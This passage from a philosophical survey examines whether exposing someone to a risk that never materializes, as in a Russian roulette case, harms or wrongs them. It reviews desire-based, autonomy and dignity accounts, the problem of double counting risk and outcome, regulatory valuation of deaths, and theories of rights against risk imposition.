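Finkelstein appeals to people's interest in getting what they want, and people want not to be at risk. Bowen thinks this account can survive Perry's dilemma about actual and informed preferences, but has a different objection. He calls a desire derivative when a person wants something only for the sake of something else, and argues that satisfying or frustrating such a desire makes no difference in itself to how well the person's life goes.

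In his first example, Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but Dan does not go. The snow seems to have done him no good, although he got what he wanted. In the second example, I want an apple, and there is one left on the tree. In one version I can reach it from the ground. In the other I need a ladder, so I also want a ladder, and there is one nearby. If derivative desires like this one counted, I would be better off in the second version, because I would satisfy two desires instead of one. But surely I gain only an apple in either version.

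Desires for safety seem to be derivative too. Target wants not to be at risk because she doesn't want to be injured or killed. If Bowen is right about derivative desires, Shooter frustrates one of Target's desires without making her worse off.

A small change to the apple example brings it closer to Roulette. Suppose I need a ladder and there is none, but then the wind blows the apple down into my hands. I never got the ladder I wanted, but I am no worse off than if I had never needed one. Target was in much the same position. She wanted safety as a means of staying alive, and although she lacked it for a moment, she stayed alive anyway.

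Bowen's argument also supports Perry's claim that setbacks to second-order interests are not harms, which Perry based partly on intuition. If welfare consists in getting what we want, Bowen explains why one such interest, the interest in not being at risk, should not count separately.

Some people may want safety for its own sake. To test this, Bowen imagines Bloggs, who does not mind whether she suffers a certain harm because she would be fully compensated, but who still wants not to be at risk of it. Bowen stipulates that the compensation also covers any anxiety and any dislike of gambling, and he finds her remaining desire very odd. Our own desires not to be at risk do not seem odd, so he infers that they ordinarily derive from other desires.

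Zhou gives the most thorough recent defence of the desire account. Zhou's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm*, uses the historical test, as Perry does, but applies it to a person's overall wellbeing. If wellbeing depends on desires, Zhou argues, people exposed to risks they do not want are harmed by the exposure alone. On this account, Target in Roulette had something she wanted until Shooter came in, and then briefly did not have it. Zhou and Perry both accept the historical test, so it cannot settle their disagreement about which losses count. The later article defends the account against the claim that there is no such thing as risk harm, which Zhou considers perhaps the most formidable objection to it.

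A defender of the desire account could answer Bowen by denying that the desire for safety is always derivative. Many people would prefer a life spent in safety to one with exactly the same experiences spent beside a chemical plant that could have exploded at any time but never did. Since neither life contains injury or worry, they seem to want safety for its own sake.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this preference. We normally choose between dangers before we know how they will turn out, so we may avoid the risk of an explosion out of habit, even when told to assume that there will not be one. Still, people want such varied things that some probably want safety for its own sake.

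Bowen also finds it very counterintuitive that, in such cases, a risk should harm people who want safety for its own sake but not people who want it only to avoid injury. This reply is unconvincing coming from him, because a defender of the desire account can give him the same answer he gave Perry. When Perry objected that a risk would not harm someone who was indifferent to it, Bowen answered that this simply follows from letting people's welfare depend on their desires.

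His better point is that what Shooter did matters morally whether Target wants safety for its own sake or only because she wants to stay alive. Its moral importance therefore cannot depend on frustrating a desire that she may not have. Some risks may still harm some people, but the desire account cannot explain in general why imposing risks is objectionable.

### Other desires, and degrees of risk

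Target certainly desires, for its own sake, not to be injured. But Shooter did not injure her, so that desire was satisfied. To appeal to this desire instead, a defender of the account would have to say that the desire was frustrated while it was uncertain whether the gun would fire.

In earlier work, Kritika Maheshwari raised a good objection to the idea that risks harm people by frustrating their desires. On common versions of the desire theory, the badness of a frustrated desire is its strength multiplied by how long it is frustrated. If your desire not to be injured has a strength of 10 units, an hour at a 50 per cent risk of injury lowers your welfare by 10 units. An hour at a 1 per cent risk lowers it by the same amount, because the desire is just as strong and is frustrated for just as long. Anyone who thinks that risks are harms will want to say that the first is worse. *A unificationist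 approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari 2024) therefore looks for a link between the wrong of risking a harm and the wrong of the corresponding act without the risk, such as killing, rather than appealing to harm.

A defender could avoid this by appealing to desires about particular levels of risk, but that brings back the reference-class problem. In Maheshwari's example, a passenger wants not to face a 50 per cent risk of dying. Her risk is 50 per cent if we class her as someone on a defective aeroplane, but 5 per cent if we class her as someone who flies on a Thursday, so whether the pilot harmed her would depend on which description we chose. By contrast, a man who stabs his friend in the leg causes the same pain however we describe what he did.

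She also points out that almost everything we do puts someone at some risk. If people want to be free of risk altogether, we harm them continually by going about our ordinary business. A defender can reply that most of these harms are tiny and easily justified, but accepting that we harm people continually means giving up the common view that harming people is especially serious.

### Lost options

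Oberdiek bases his account on autonomy, not on what people want. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of acceptable options. Oberdiek argues that some risks remove options from that range, as a trap does.

Bowen objects that some of the people we can put at risk have no autonomy to lose. Playing Russian roulette with a baby, or with someone in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease, is clearly objectionable, but it takes away no choice they are able to make. Placani gives a similar example of someone who fires a gun at a patient in a coma.

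A sleeping adult is a harder case, because Target will have plenty of choices to make when she wakes up. Bowen replies that Shooter endangered those choices but did not remove any of them. He compares Shooter to a man who secretly locks one of two doors. A woman who doesn't know this happens to go through the other door, and then has to choose between two more. The man may have spoiled her first choice. He also risked her never having the second, but she did have it, and he did not interfere with it.

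Oberdiek has a better example than Roulette. Someone fires a gun at you and the bullet flies just past your head, without your noticing. You lost a safe option, at least for an instant, because a step to the left would have killed you. That was a fact, so we can describe your loss without mentioning probability. Like the man with one kidney, you lost something definite. In Roulette, if the chamber under the hammer was empty, the gun would not have hurt Target whether she rolled over, sat up or stayed where she was. The autonomy account may therefore identify a harm in some cases where people are at risk, but the harm is the loss of a safe option and not the risk.

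Maheshwari finds another difficulty in the comparison with traps. Oberdiek says that a risk reduces autonomy because it involves the possibility of harm, whatever the probability. Suppose there were three traps outside your front door, and they worked one time in two, one time in twenty, and one time in two hundred. On this view each would reduce your autonomy equally, because each could injure you, even though the first is a hundred times as likely to catch you as the third. Oberdiek could say that an option becomes less acceptable as it becomes more dangerous. But then he would need the probability, and he would have to answer Rowe and Perry about what kind of probability it is.

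### Disrespect

Placani's dignity account handles the cases of babies and sleepers more easily because it appeals to an interest in respect, and we can disrespect someone who cannot choose anything.

Bowen thinks the account gets the explanation backwards. Shooter's act is disrespectful because Target was entitled not to be treated that way, so the disrespect cannot explain why she had that entitlement. Placani's own account seems to confirm this order, since she says that nobody can violate another person's dignity without acting wrongly. She first argues that trying to harm someone is wrong because of the aim, and only then that the wrong is also a harm. Anyone who accepts the no-wrong thesis can therefore reject her argument at the first step.

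But someone who thinks Shooter wronged Target cannot use this objection to show that Shooter did Target no harm. An insult that hurts only because it is unfair still hurts. Bowen has shown that the harm cannot be the basic explanation of the wrong. He suggests that the explanation lies in how easily Target could have come to harm.

Rowe has the better argument for the no-harm thesis, that Beth insults Adam just as much when her round is a blank. This argument does not depend on whether the outcome is open, as long as Beth believes that a live round may fire. Placani could reply that treating someone with contempt is worse when the danger is real. That may be so, but she would then have to explain what the danger adds to the contempt, and appealing to dignity does not do that.

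### Harm that a risk causes

The idea that risks are harms may get some of its appeal from cases in which risks have bad effects. Maheshwari distinguishes the claim that being at risk constitutes a harm, because it is itself a way of being worse off, from the claim that it causes harm, for instance by frightening people. She rejects the first claim and accepts the second for a limited range of cases. The danger from a reckless driver causes you a good deal of stress if you see the car coming and have to jump out of the way, but not if you are walking blindfolded and never know about it.

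The no-harm thesis concerns the exposure itself, so these effects do not threaten it. It is also not obvious that the risk causes them. Maheshwari imagines that the driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting you but you think it is one in two. Your terror then comes more from your estimate than from the actual danger. Similarly, someone who saw Beth aiming at her might be just as terrified of the blank. In other cases the danger does explain the fear, as when an engineer finds a crack in a dam and the people downstream lose sleep over it.

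Other people's fears can also harm someone who has none. If buyers hear that a factory may have polluted the land under a house, the price may fall before the owner hears the news, even if nobody ever falls ill. His financial loss is an ordinary harm, and it would be just as large if the factory were clean and the buyers had believed a false rumour.

### How far the objections reach

None of these objections defeats every account of risk harm. Rowe's point about Beth's credence works against accounts that define risk as what someone believes, unless the interest at stake is an interest in other people's attitudes. The predictor argument applies more widely, because it does not matter to the guardian whether the supposed harm is to Adam's preferences, his autonomy or something else. But it works only against accounts that define risk as a frequency, and only where the facts have settled the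 outcome.

Bowen's argument about derivative desires targets the desire account, but it also threatens Stefánsson's appeal to an interest in safety if people have that interest only because they want to avoid injury. It does not affect the other two accounts, since people value their autonomy and dignity for their own sake. The examples of the sleeper and the coma patient count only against the autonomy account. Infants are also a problem for the desire account, because a newborn has no wishes about risk. The charge that disrespect presupposes a wrong applies only to Placani, and even if it succeeds, she can still say that the wrong is a harm.

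The remaining claim is much narrower than Finkelstein's. A risk might still harm someone who wants safety for its own sake if the outcome is really open, though we would need to explain why a greater danger harms her more. Another of Bowen's objections would rule out even this claim, because it applies whatever the person's interest and whatever kind of probability is involved. If risks were harms, two people who suffered exactly the same injury would have suffered different amounts of harm whenever one had been in greater danger beforehand.

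## The problem of counting both the risk and the outcome

Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, quotes an example that Finkelstein uses to make it plausible that risk is itself a harm. An airline neglects its planes, and an engine fails during a flight. The plane lands safely, and a passenger learns of the failure only after he gets off. Finkelstein thinks it plausible that the flight harmed him, since he was worse off than passengers in sound planes. Suppose instead that the engine failure causes a rough landing in which he breaks a leg. In a sound plane, a gust of wind causes an equally rough landing, and another passenger breaks a leg in the same way. If Finkelstein is right, the first passenger should be worse off than the second because he has suffered a dangerous flight as well as a broken leg, but it is hard to believe that he is.

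Bowen calls this the magnitude of harm problem and illustrates it with a numerical example. Someone imposes a 0.5 risk of electrocution on one person and a 0.25 risk of the same electrocution on another. Call them Hal and Lou, and let the electrocution be a harm of 100. For illustration, Bowen equates risk harm with expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Hal's risk harm is then 50 and Lou's is 25. If neither risk materializes, Hal has suffered more harm than Lou, as anyone who believes in risk harm would expect. If both materialize, each man also suffers 100 in what Finkelstein calls outcome harm, the ordinary harm that follows when a risk materializes. The totals are 150 for Hal and 125 for Lou, though the same shock seems to have harmed them equally.

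Bowen argues that, all things considered, Hal still does not seem to have suffered more harm than Lou. He is responding to the objection that we call them equal only because we are thinking of the shock and forgetting the risk. The judgment is even clearer when nobody is to blame. If lightning strikes one hiker on an exposed ridge and another in a sheltered valley, and their injuries are identical, it would be strange to say that the hiker on the ridge suffered more harm.

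Adding the two harms can also give unequal injuries the same total. Suppose someone faces an 87.5 per cent risk of a harm of 80 and then suffers it. Their total is 70 plus 80, or 150, the same as Hal's, although their injury is less serious.

The same problem arises with other figures for anyone who thinks that a greater risk is a greater harm, that the same injury is equally harmful whatever the risk beforehand, and that the two harms should be added together. According to Bowen, Finkelstein and Placani share the intuition that the totals should be equal in cases like this.

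### Absorption

Finkelstein's solution is to stop adding the two harms once the injury has happened. The injury then absorbs the risk harm, so Hal and Lou each end up with a total harm of 100. If they had escaped the shock, they would have had only their risk harms of 50 and 25.

Placani accepts this solution and also uses it to answer a worry about infinite regress. Suppose a car skids towards a pedestrian, and his risk of a broken leg climbs from 10 per cent to 30, 60 and 99 per cent before the car hits him and breaks his leg. If each of these risks is a separate harm, he has suffered all of them as well as the broken leg, and we could make the total as large as we liked by dividing the skid into shorter moments. Placani compares a risk to a seed and the injury to the plant that grows from it. The plant includes the seed, so once we have counted the injury, we should not count the risk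 again.

On Placani's account, risk harms are absorbed into the injury only if the injury occurs. If the driver stops an inch short, the pedestrian has still suffered the whole series of risk harms. She would need another rule for near misses, such as counting only the highest risk the pedestrian faced.

One of Bowen's two objections to absorption is that it lacks a rationale. Finkelstein says that risk harm "does not evaporate the moment it is clear no outcome harm will result". Risk harm therefore remains if nobody gets hurt but not if somebody does, and it is not obvious why.

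The desire account suggests an explanation. Perhaps Hal wanted safety only to avoid an electric shock, so once he is shocked, his frustrated desire for safety no longer matters separately. But if Bowen is right about derivative desires, frustrating this one would not have harmed Hal even if he had escaped the shock. If Hal wanted safety for its own sake, frustrating that desire may well have harmed him, but then it is unclear why the shock should cancel that harm.

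The comparison with a seed has a similar weakness. Placani answers the charge that calling a risk of harm a harm is circular by insisting that the two harms differ in kind. The risk is an affront to dignity, while the harm it threatens might be a bullet wound. This makes it hard to see how the wound could include the affront. In one of her examples, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, but a car blocks her shot. Placani thinks the mother is worse off for having been a target. Suppose the car had come a moment later and the bullet had hit the mother in the arm. If being a target is a harm when the shot is blocked, it is surely still a harm when she is also wounded.

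Bowen's other objection is about how much harm the shock adds. With absorption, the shock raises Hal's harm from 50 to 100 and Lou's from 25 to 100, so it makes Hal worse off by 50 and Lou by 75. Bowen takes the outcome harm to be exactly this difference, and he finds it implausible that the same shock should do more harm to Lou, who was in less danger.

The figures themselves are coherent. Finkelstein could say that exposure to a risk is like a deposit on the injury. If two people put down deposits of £50 and £25 on identical £100 bicycles, they have £50 and £75 left to pay.

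But this has an odd consequence if someone can still help. Suppose that both wires are about to go live and a rescuer has time to cut only one. Cutting Lou's wire would spare him 75, while cutting Hal's would spare him only 50, so it follows that she should save Lou because he was in less danger earlier. That seems a bad reason. Saying that both men now face near-certain electrocution would not help, because each would then already have suffered a risk harm of nearly 100, and cutting either wire would achieve almost nothing.

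Bowen also considers a defence based on pre-emption. If one assassin shoots a man whom another would otherwise have shot, the first assassin harms him, although he is no worse off than he would have been. Perhaps the shock likewise does Hal the full 100 of harm, even though it leaves him only 50 worse off. With the assassins, however, we can see why the harms do not add up, since the man has only one life to lose. Bowen doubts that anyone can give a good explanation of why a risk should pre-empt part of the harm of an injury.

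### The effect on decisions

Bowen's argument concerns people who have already been injured. Counting both harms also affects decisions about future risks, although the calculations here are not his. If a harm of size H has probability p, the expected harm is pH. Someone who also counts risk harm has to add another pH, which the person at risk will suffer however things turn out, so the expected total is 2pH.

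With absorption, there is a probability p that the total will be H, and a probability of 1 − p that it will be pH. The expected total is pH + (1 − p)pH, which simplifies to p(2 − p)H. For a harm of 100, the figures are as follows:

| Probability of the harm | Expected harm | Expected total, counting both | Expected total, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
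| 0.25 | 25 | 50 | 43.75 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | just under 0.0002 |

Absorption removes the double counting when the harm is certain, but it makes almost no difference when the risk is small. Many of the risks that governments regulate are small. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, we should expect one death. Counting both the risks and the death gives the equivalent of two deaths, and absorption reduces that total only to 1.999999.

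Absorption may distort decisions more than simple addition does. If we treat a certain harm as a risk of 100 per cent and also count chances of benefit as benefits, addition doubles everything and leaves every comparison between options unchanged. Absorption instead multiplies expected harm by 2 − p, where p is the probability of harm, which nearly doubles small risks but leaves certain harms as they were. For example, an agency might have to either let one identified person die or expose 600,000 people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Exposing them would cause 0.6 deaths on average, but under absorption this counts as almost 1.2, so the agency should let the identified person die. An agency that wanted to minimize expected deaths would expose the 600,000 people.

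### Changing the size or kind of risk harm

Bowen himself calls the assumption that risk harm equals expected harm crude, and believers in risk harm have good reason to drop it. Suppose Shooter had loaded five of the six chambers and Target had slept through the click of the empty one. On that assumption, Target would have suffered five-sixths of the harm of death, despite waking up uninjured.

If risk harm is only a tenth of expected harm, Hal's total is 105, Lou's is 102.5, and one expected death counts as 1.1. The totals still differ, but by so little that we might not notice it when we intuitively judge that the men suffered equally. In the original Roulette, with one loaded chamber, Target's risk harm would be a sixtieth of the harm of death. If death would deprive her of sixty good years, that is like losing one of them, which is still a lot for something she slept through. A smaller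 fraction would be easier to accept, but risk harm would then do little to explain why Target's right against Shooter seems so stringent.

Another option is to say that every exposure does the same small amount of harm, whatever the probability. This makes Hal and Lou equal, but it also makes a one-in-a-million risk as harmful as an even chance. Another problem arises when many people are exposed. If each exposure were one ten-thousandth as bad as death, exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million risk would do as much harm as a hundred deaths, in addition to the one death we should expect.

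Someone might instead say that if a risk materializes, its probability must have been 1 all along, so Hal and Lou faced the same risk. Bowen replies that by the same reasoning, a risk that never materializes must have had a probability of 0, so it could not have harmed anyone. Stefánsson's account of objective probability has this result if the world is deterministic. If the outcomes were undetermined, his ideal reasoner could still put Hal's chance of a shock at 0.5 and Lou's at 0.25, and the magnitude problem would return.

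Placani's appeal to dignity avoids double counting better if she gives up absorption. An insult and an electric shock are separate harms, so adding them together does not count anything twice. The hikers are also equally badly off, since lightning does not insult anyone. Bowen objects that exposing someone to a greater risk is plausibly more disrespectful, in which case Hal is again worse off than Lou. Placani could reply that the insult depends on what the person imposing the risk was trying to do, and that a would-be murderer with poor aim shows his victim no more respect than a good shot does. But if the insult does not depend on the probability at all, it is no longer a harm of being at risk. This account also fails to explain how the airline passenger is harmed if the company was merely careless.

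A simpler explanation is that whoever exposed the two men to the risk wronged Hal more than Lou without harming him more. Bowen points out that the magnitude problem leaves this possibility open. On this view, each man suffers a harm of 100, and one expected death counts as one death. It also seems right that exposing someone to an even chance of electrocution is worse conduct than exposing him to a one-in-four chance. But this explanation requires giving up risk harm, and anyone who accepts the no-wrong thesis cannot use it.

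### Deaths and risks in regulation

Regulators can count the deaths that a hazard causes, the risk it imposes on everyone exposed to it, or both. In his 2003 article, Adler writes that American agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency invariably treat premature death as a harm to the person who dies, and often treat being at risk of death as an additional harm. He concludes that epistemic risk, which he calls risk in the Bayesian sense, makes a person worse off, but that risk as a frequency does not. Agencies typically decide how strictly to regulate a toxin partly by looking at the frequency of death for a highly exposed or representative person, and Adler thinks they should stop doing so.

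Adler's 2025 book is more specific about when beliefs matter. He distinguishes two ways a risk of death might count. It can count against an action, because a higher chance of dying early worsens a person's prospects. It might also help determine how well her life went, along with how long she lived and what else happened to her. Anyone who cares about preventing deaths can accept the first, but accepting the second as well may lead to double counting.

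Adler allows risk to count in the second way in two cases. A person's belief that she may die can be part of being afraid, and someone else's belief that he may kill her can be part of an indignity, as when he plays Russian roulette behind the back of a victim he despises. Fear and contempt are bad for her even if she survives, so counting them does not count a death twice. Adler does not count frequencies this way. Some people might prefer a lower frequency of death even if their lives were otherwise the same, but he thinks this preference is unusual enough for policy analysts to ignore.

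Adler, in *Against 'Individual Risk'*, also objects to agencies using individual risk, the extra probability of death that a hazard imposes on a particular person, to choose which hazards to regulate. He argues that they should use population risk, the number of deaths a hazard causes, or some other measure that depends on how many people are exposed. Suppose one factory exposes ten people to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and another exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk. An agency that acted only on individual risks above one in ten thousand would regulate the first factory, where it should expect 0.01 deaths, and ignore the second, where it should expect ten.

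Double counting can also occur when agencies put a monetary value on safety. The standard measure, the value of a statistical life, is based on what people are willing to pay to reduce their risk of death. If each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The $10 already reflects whatever each person dislikes about being at risk, so an agency that added a separate sum for the exposure would count it twice.

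When the EPA announced its 2024 standard for fine particles in the air, it estimated that the standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and produce up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, as quoted in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. If the agency had also counted the risk to each person as a harm equal to the expected harm, it would have counted those deaths as up to 9,000, although the standard would not have saved any more lives. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in 2026 the agency set a precedent for ignoring its long-standing estimates of health benefits, so its monetary comparison of costs and benefits may no longer include the deaths a rule prevents.

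## Whether imposing a risk that comes to nothing wrongs anyone

We can say that whoever endangered Hal and Lou wronged Hal more only if we reject the no-wrong thesis. People who hold that thesis can agree that Shooter did something terrible in Roulette. They deny only that she breached a duty to Target.

### Wrongdoing and culpability

Hurd (2003) states the thesis most bluntly in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, where she endorses the maxim "No harm, no foul". She had argued for much of the view in the 1990s, notably in "The Deontology of Negligence" (1996).

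In 2003 Hurd argued against the legal theorist George Fletcher, who held that people have a right to roughly the same degree of security as everyone else. On his theory, a man who keeps an ocelot next door to a family with goldfish imposes a risk on them that they do not impose on him, and he has to compensate them if the ocelot mauls their child. Hurd points out that if the unequal risk itself wrongs the family, he wrongs them as soon as he brings the animal home. They should then have a claim even if it never leaves its cage, and she thinks they have none.

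Hurd's reason is that we should judge acts and agents separately. She defines wrongdoing as inflicting an unjustified harm on another person, and admits that this is not how people ordinarily use the word. An agent may be culpable, however, for taking a risk that would violate somebody's rights if it materialized. Shooter is therefore very culpable, and a criminal court may have good reason to punish her. But she did not wrong Target, because she inflicted no harm when she pulled the trigger.

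Applied to Roulette, her argument is:

1. To wrong a person is to breach a duty owed to her.
2. The only relevant duty Shooter owed Target was not to inflict unjustified harm on her.
3. Shooter inflicted no harm on Target.
4. So Shooter did not wrong Target.

The third premise follows from the no-harm thesis. The second needs defending, because Shooter might also have owed Target a duty not to endanger her.

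### Whether duties follow the facts

Hurd begins much as Perry does in his argument from knowledge. She assumes that physical laws determine what happens, at least to objects as large as bullets, so an all-knowing God would see no risks. Unlike Perry, she draws a conclusion about duties as well as harms.

Hurd asks whose evidence should determine whether the ocelot's owner has acted wrongly. Using his own evidence or the family's would be arbitrary, and on God's evidence there is no risk. That leaves the evidence of an idealized observer who knows more than the neighbours and less than God. Hurd finds it unintelligible that the owner does wrong because of how things look from a position that nobody involved occupies.

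She grants that frequencies are objective, but doubts that they help Fletcher, who has to compare everything each neighbour risks doing to the other. Ocelots tend to pounce from high places. If we classify this as a "risk from above", an ocelot's owner seems to be on a par with a neighbour who hangs heavy safes over the pavement, and perhaps with people who play golf or keep pigeons. If we use narrower categories, hardly any two risks are alike enough to compare.

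This objection is strong against a right to equal security, but weak against a right not to have someone play Russian roulette on you. Target's complaint does not depend on comparing this risk with the risks she imposes on Shooter. We also do not need an idealized observer to assess the risk, because Shooter could tell from her own evidence that she had a one-in-six chance of killing Target.

Someone who thinks that all duties are fact-relative will reply that this evidence was misleading. Thomson discussed a case in which a man gives a woman a pill that he thinks is medicine but is a deadly poison. It is natural to say that he ought not to give it to her, whatever he believes. If the facts can make an innocent-looking act impermissible, perhaps they can also make a dangerous-looking act permissible. According to *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997), Thomson did not endorse the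 view that only actual consequences matter, but cautiously suggested that it is very hard to see what is wrong with it.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) replies that we should ask how we know about the poison. What people ought to do depends on what we can reasonably expect them to know when they have to decide, not on what they learn afterwards. He imagines a man who finds a pistol on a table, has no idea whether it is loaded, aims it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so the companion was never in danger, but Steigleder thinks the companion had a right not to be treated this way, even if he did not notice it.

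Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, objects that if rights depended on evidence, my rights would change whenever other people acquired new evidence, when it seems that they have only learned more about the rights I already had. I would also have no right against an act that is going to harm me if the best available evidence didn't indicate that it would. On this view, if nobody could have known about the poison, the person who swallowed it had no right not to be given it, which is hard to accept.

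These problems arise only if all duties are evidence-relative. Shooter might owe Target both a fact-relative duty not to kill her and an evidence-relative duty not to do things that, as far as Shooter can tell, may well kill her. The pill case supports the first duty without counting against the second, so anyone who thinks the first is the only duty needs a further argument.

### Perry's second-order rights

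Perry agrees with Hurd about probability but not about rights. His position is easy to misread. Some writers cite his 2001 essay on responsibility for outcomes to support the view that risk in itself does not matter morally, while others list his 2007 and 2014 chapters among the defences of rights against risk.

On Steigleder's reading, the main claims are consistent despite the apparent change of mind, and the later work tries to show how imposing a risk can violate rights without being a harm. If he ever denied that risk matters as a kind of harm, that would still leave room for a right against having it imposed.

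Perry's argument for such a right uses the interest theory of rights, which Joseph Raz and others developed. On this theory, a person has a right when an interest of hers is important enough to put other people under a duty. Perry thinks our core interests give us rights against injury, and our second-order interest in not being endangered by others gives us a second-order right. On his view, setting back a second-order interest can therefore be a wrong, but it is not a harm.

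The clearest qualification, which concerns harm, is in a footnote to the 2007 chapter. Perry had discussed a toxin that sickens a quarter of the workers who breathe it, and had assumed that it affects only those with certain characteristics. He accepts in the footnote, citing the philosopher Peter Railton, that many risks are more complicated. A dose might change every worker's body without causing symptoms, but make it easier for something else to cause the disease later. Steigleder concludes that risks can sometimes be harms, though one could also say that the bodily change is the harm.

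The original toxin is more of a problem for Perry's account of rights. If a hundred workers breathe it and only twenty-five are susceptible, it cannot make the other seventy-five ill. Steigleder finds it unclear how exposing these seventy-five could threaten the interests their rights are supposed to protect. Like Oberdiek, he also thinks Perry has to show that second-order interests are strong enough to put anyone under a duty.

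Steigleder's own solution is that nobody can rule out that any given worker is susceptible. An employer who owes each worker a duty not to make him ill therefore risks breaching that duty to each of them. A duty that let the employer take that risk whenever he liked, provided he was lucky, would be odd. This solution extends the right to all hundred workers, but only by making it depend on the evidence about who is susceptible.

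### A right that everyone infringes

Thomson's main reason for rejecting a right against being put at risk is that other people would infringe it constantly. This objection, which McCarthy reports from *The Realm of Rights* (1990), has little to do with determinism. Someone who drives past your house may impose a one-in-ten-million risk of death on you, but it seems absurd to say that she has infringed your rights. McCarthy tentatively suggests that Thomson did not expect a theory of rights to explain the morality of imposing risks at all.

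Thomson considers limiting the right to high risks, but rejects this too. McCarthy rejects the restriction for his own reasons, one of which comes from an example. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour will face a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a one-in-a-million risk. If only the first risk counts as high, then only using the pond would infringe a right, even though the expected number of deaths is one for the river and a hundred-thousandth for the pond.

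McCarthy instead defends an unrestricted right, which he calls the Risk Thesis. It says that we have a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us. He accepts that drivers infringe this right all the time, but denies that this makes their driving wrong. Following Thomson's own work on rights, he holds that infringing a right is permissible if it does enough good compared with the burden on the person who has the right. For example, if I will die without a drug that you own, and you are away on holiday, I may take some of it even though you have a right that I not do so.

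McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm. Very little good is needed to justify a Sunday drive, but justifying speeding takes something like getting a badly injured person to hospital. Perhaps no amount of good could justify exposing someone to a very high dose of radiation, except in cases such as self-defence. Because the burden lies in someone's prospects, McCarthy does not have to say that the person's life has gone worse if no harm results.

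McCarthy defends the Risk Thesis by arguing that it explains several features of the ethics of risk together. An experimenter may expose someone to radiation only if that person consents, which is how rights generally work. A driver does not have to ask everyone along the road, because finding them all would be too difficult. The thesis also helps to explain when we may use force. We may not use it to stop people from being rude, although rudeness can be impermissible, or to stop a neighbour from lighting her gas stove, although that puts us at some risk. McCarthy suggests that we may use it, within limits, to stop someone from impermissibly infringing a right. He gives a similar account of punishment. He also thinks the right against risk supports duties to compensate, which raise separate questions about luck.

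### Low-risk Russian roulette

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) asks how a right against risk could cover Russian roulette without covering making toast. A toaster can start a fire that kills the man next door. The chance is tiny, but so is the benefit of having toast rather than bread. If a wish for toast is enough to justify infringing a neighbour's right, the right cannot be worth much. Smith finds this jarring, and other writers call it the "cheapening of rights" problem.

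Going back to a threshold would not help, because no probability separates what Shooter does from what a person making toast does. Suppose that someone hides one bullet among a hundred thousand six-chamber revolvers, and Shooter picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at Target. The chance of killing Target is one in 600,000, which is below a threshold of one in 500,000. With more revolvers, the chance could fall below any threshold, or below the risk from a toaster. Yet no amount of fun would justify Shooter's game, and Smith thinks that we could still use force to prevent it and punish Shooter for playing.

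McCarthy considered a similar pair of cases, a Sunday drive and a game of roulette with a million chambers. He suggested that intentions make the difference, because the player intends to impose a risk and the driver only foresees it. Smith replies with two variations. In one, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He only wants the toast, but playing for that reason is hardly better than playing for the thrill. In the other, a man who does not want toast switches on his toaster purely to put his neighbour at risk. That is nasty, but breaking his fingers to stop him would be excessive.

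Smith's own solution uses a different notion of risk, which depends on how abnormal it would be for an act to result in harm. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If Target were shot, that would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If a toaster killed the neighbour, we would want to know about the wiring, and why nobody put out the fire. On this view, we have a right that others not act in ways that could harm us without anything abnormal happening. Shooter infringes this right, but the person making toast does not.

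This depends on what needs explaining, which is not always easy to judge. A granite wall gives off a little radiation. If chance alone determines which rays damage a cell, a neighbour's cancer might need no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket, and building the wall would then infringe the neighbour's right. Smith could say that a cancer requires several unusual events in a row, but it is unclear whether those events need explaining or are merely improbable.

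The argument from constant infringement counts against a right to be free of every risk, but it does not establish that imposing a risk that comes to nothing wrongs no one. People do not constantly impose risks like that of playing Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate, so a right against such risks would not be constantly infringed.

### A person left untouched

Hurd has a simpler argument that does not depend on how many rights a theory can tolerate. Suppose you walk under a safe that someone has hung over the pavement. It never falls, and you never find out it was there. Hurd asks how this could have made your life worse. Freedom from harm is a good, but she thinks that freedom from a risk that you never knew about and that never materialized is not. If you have lost nothing, it is hard to see what you have to complain about.

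Bowen gives examples of people who seem to have a complaint although they were not harmed overall. A flight attendant dislikes a passenger and refuses to let her on the plane, which then crashes and kills everyone on board. His refusal saved her life, but she can still object to it. Likewise, the first of the two assassins surely wrongs his victim, even though the second would otherwise have shot the victim.

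These examples refute "No harm, no foul" only if we use the counterfactual test of harm. On the historical test, the first assassin plainly harmed his victim, and the passenger arguably lost something when she lost her seat. Perry's example, in which A breaks a promise to B to turn a pirouette, is a better counterexample because B seems to have lost nothing on either test. But B had a right to the pirouette because A promised it to him. Shooter promised Target nothing, so Target's right would need a different source.

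Parr and Slavny, in their 2019 article, argue that the wrongness of imposing a risk does not need a separate source. If an act is wrong, for whatever reason, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. For example, if I ought not to read your diary, I ought not to open a notebook that is very likely to be your diary, and we can explain this without supposing that you have a further interest in my leaving notebooks alone. On their view, whatever makes killing Target wrong also explains why it is wrong to risk killing her. This explains why Shooter's act was wrong, but it does not yet show that Shooter owed it to Target not to do it. That is a natural next step, since killing is wrong largely because of what it does to the victim.

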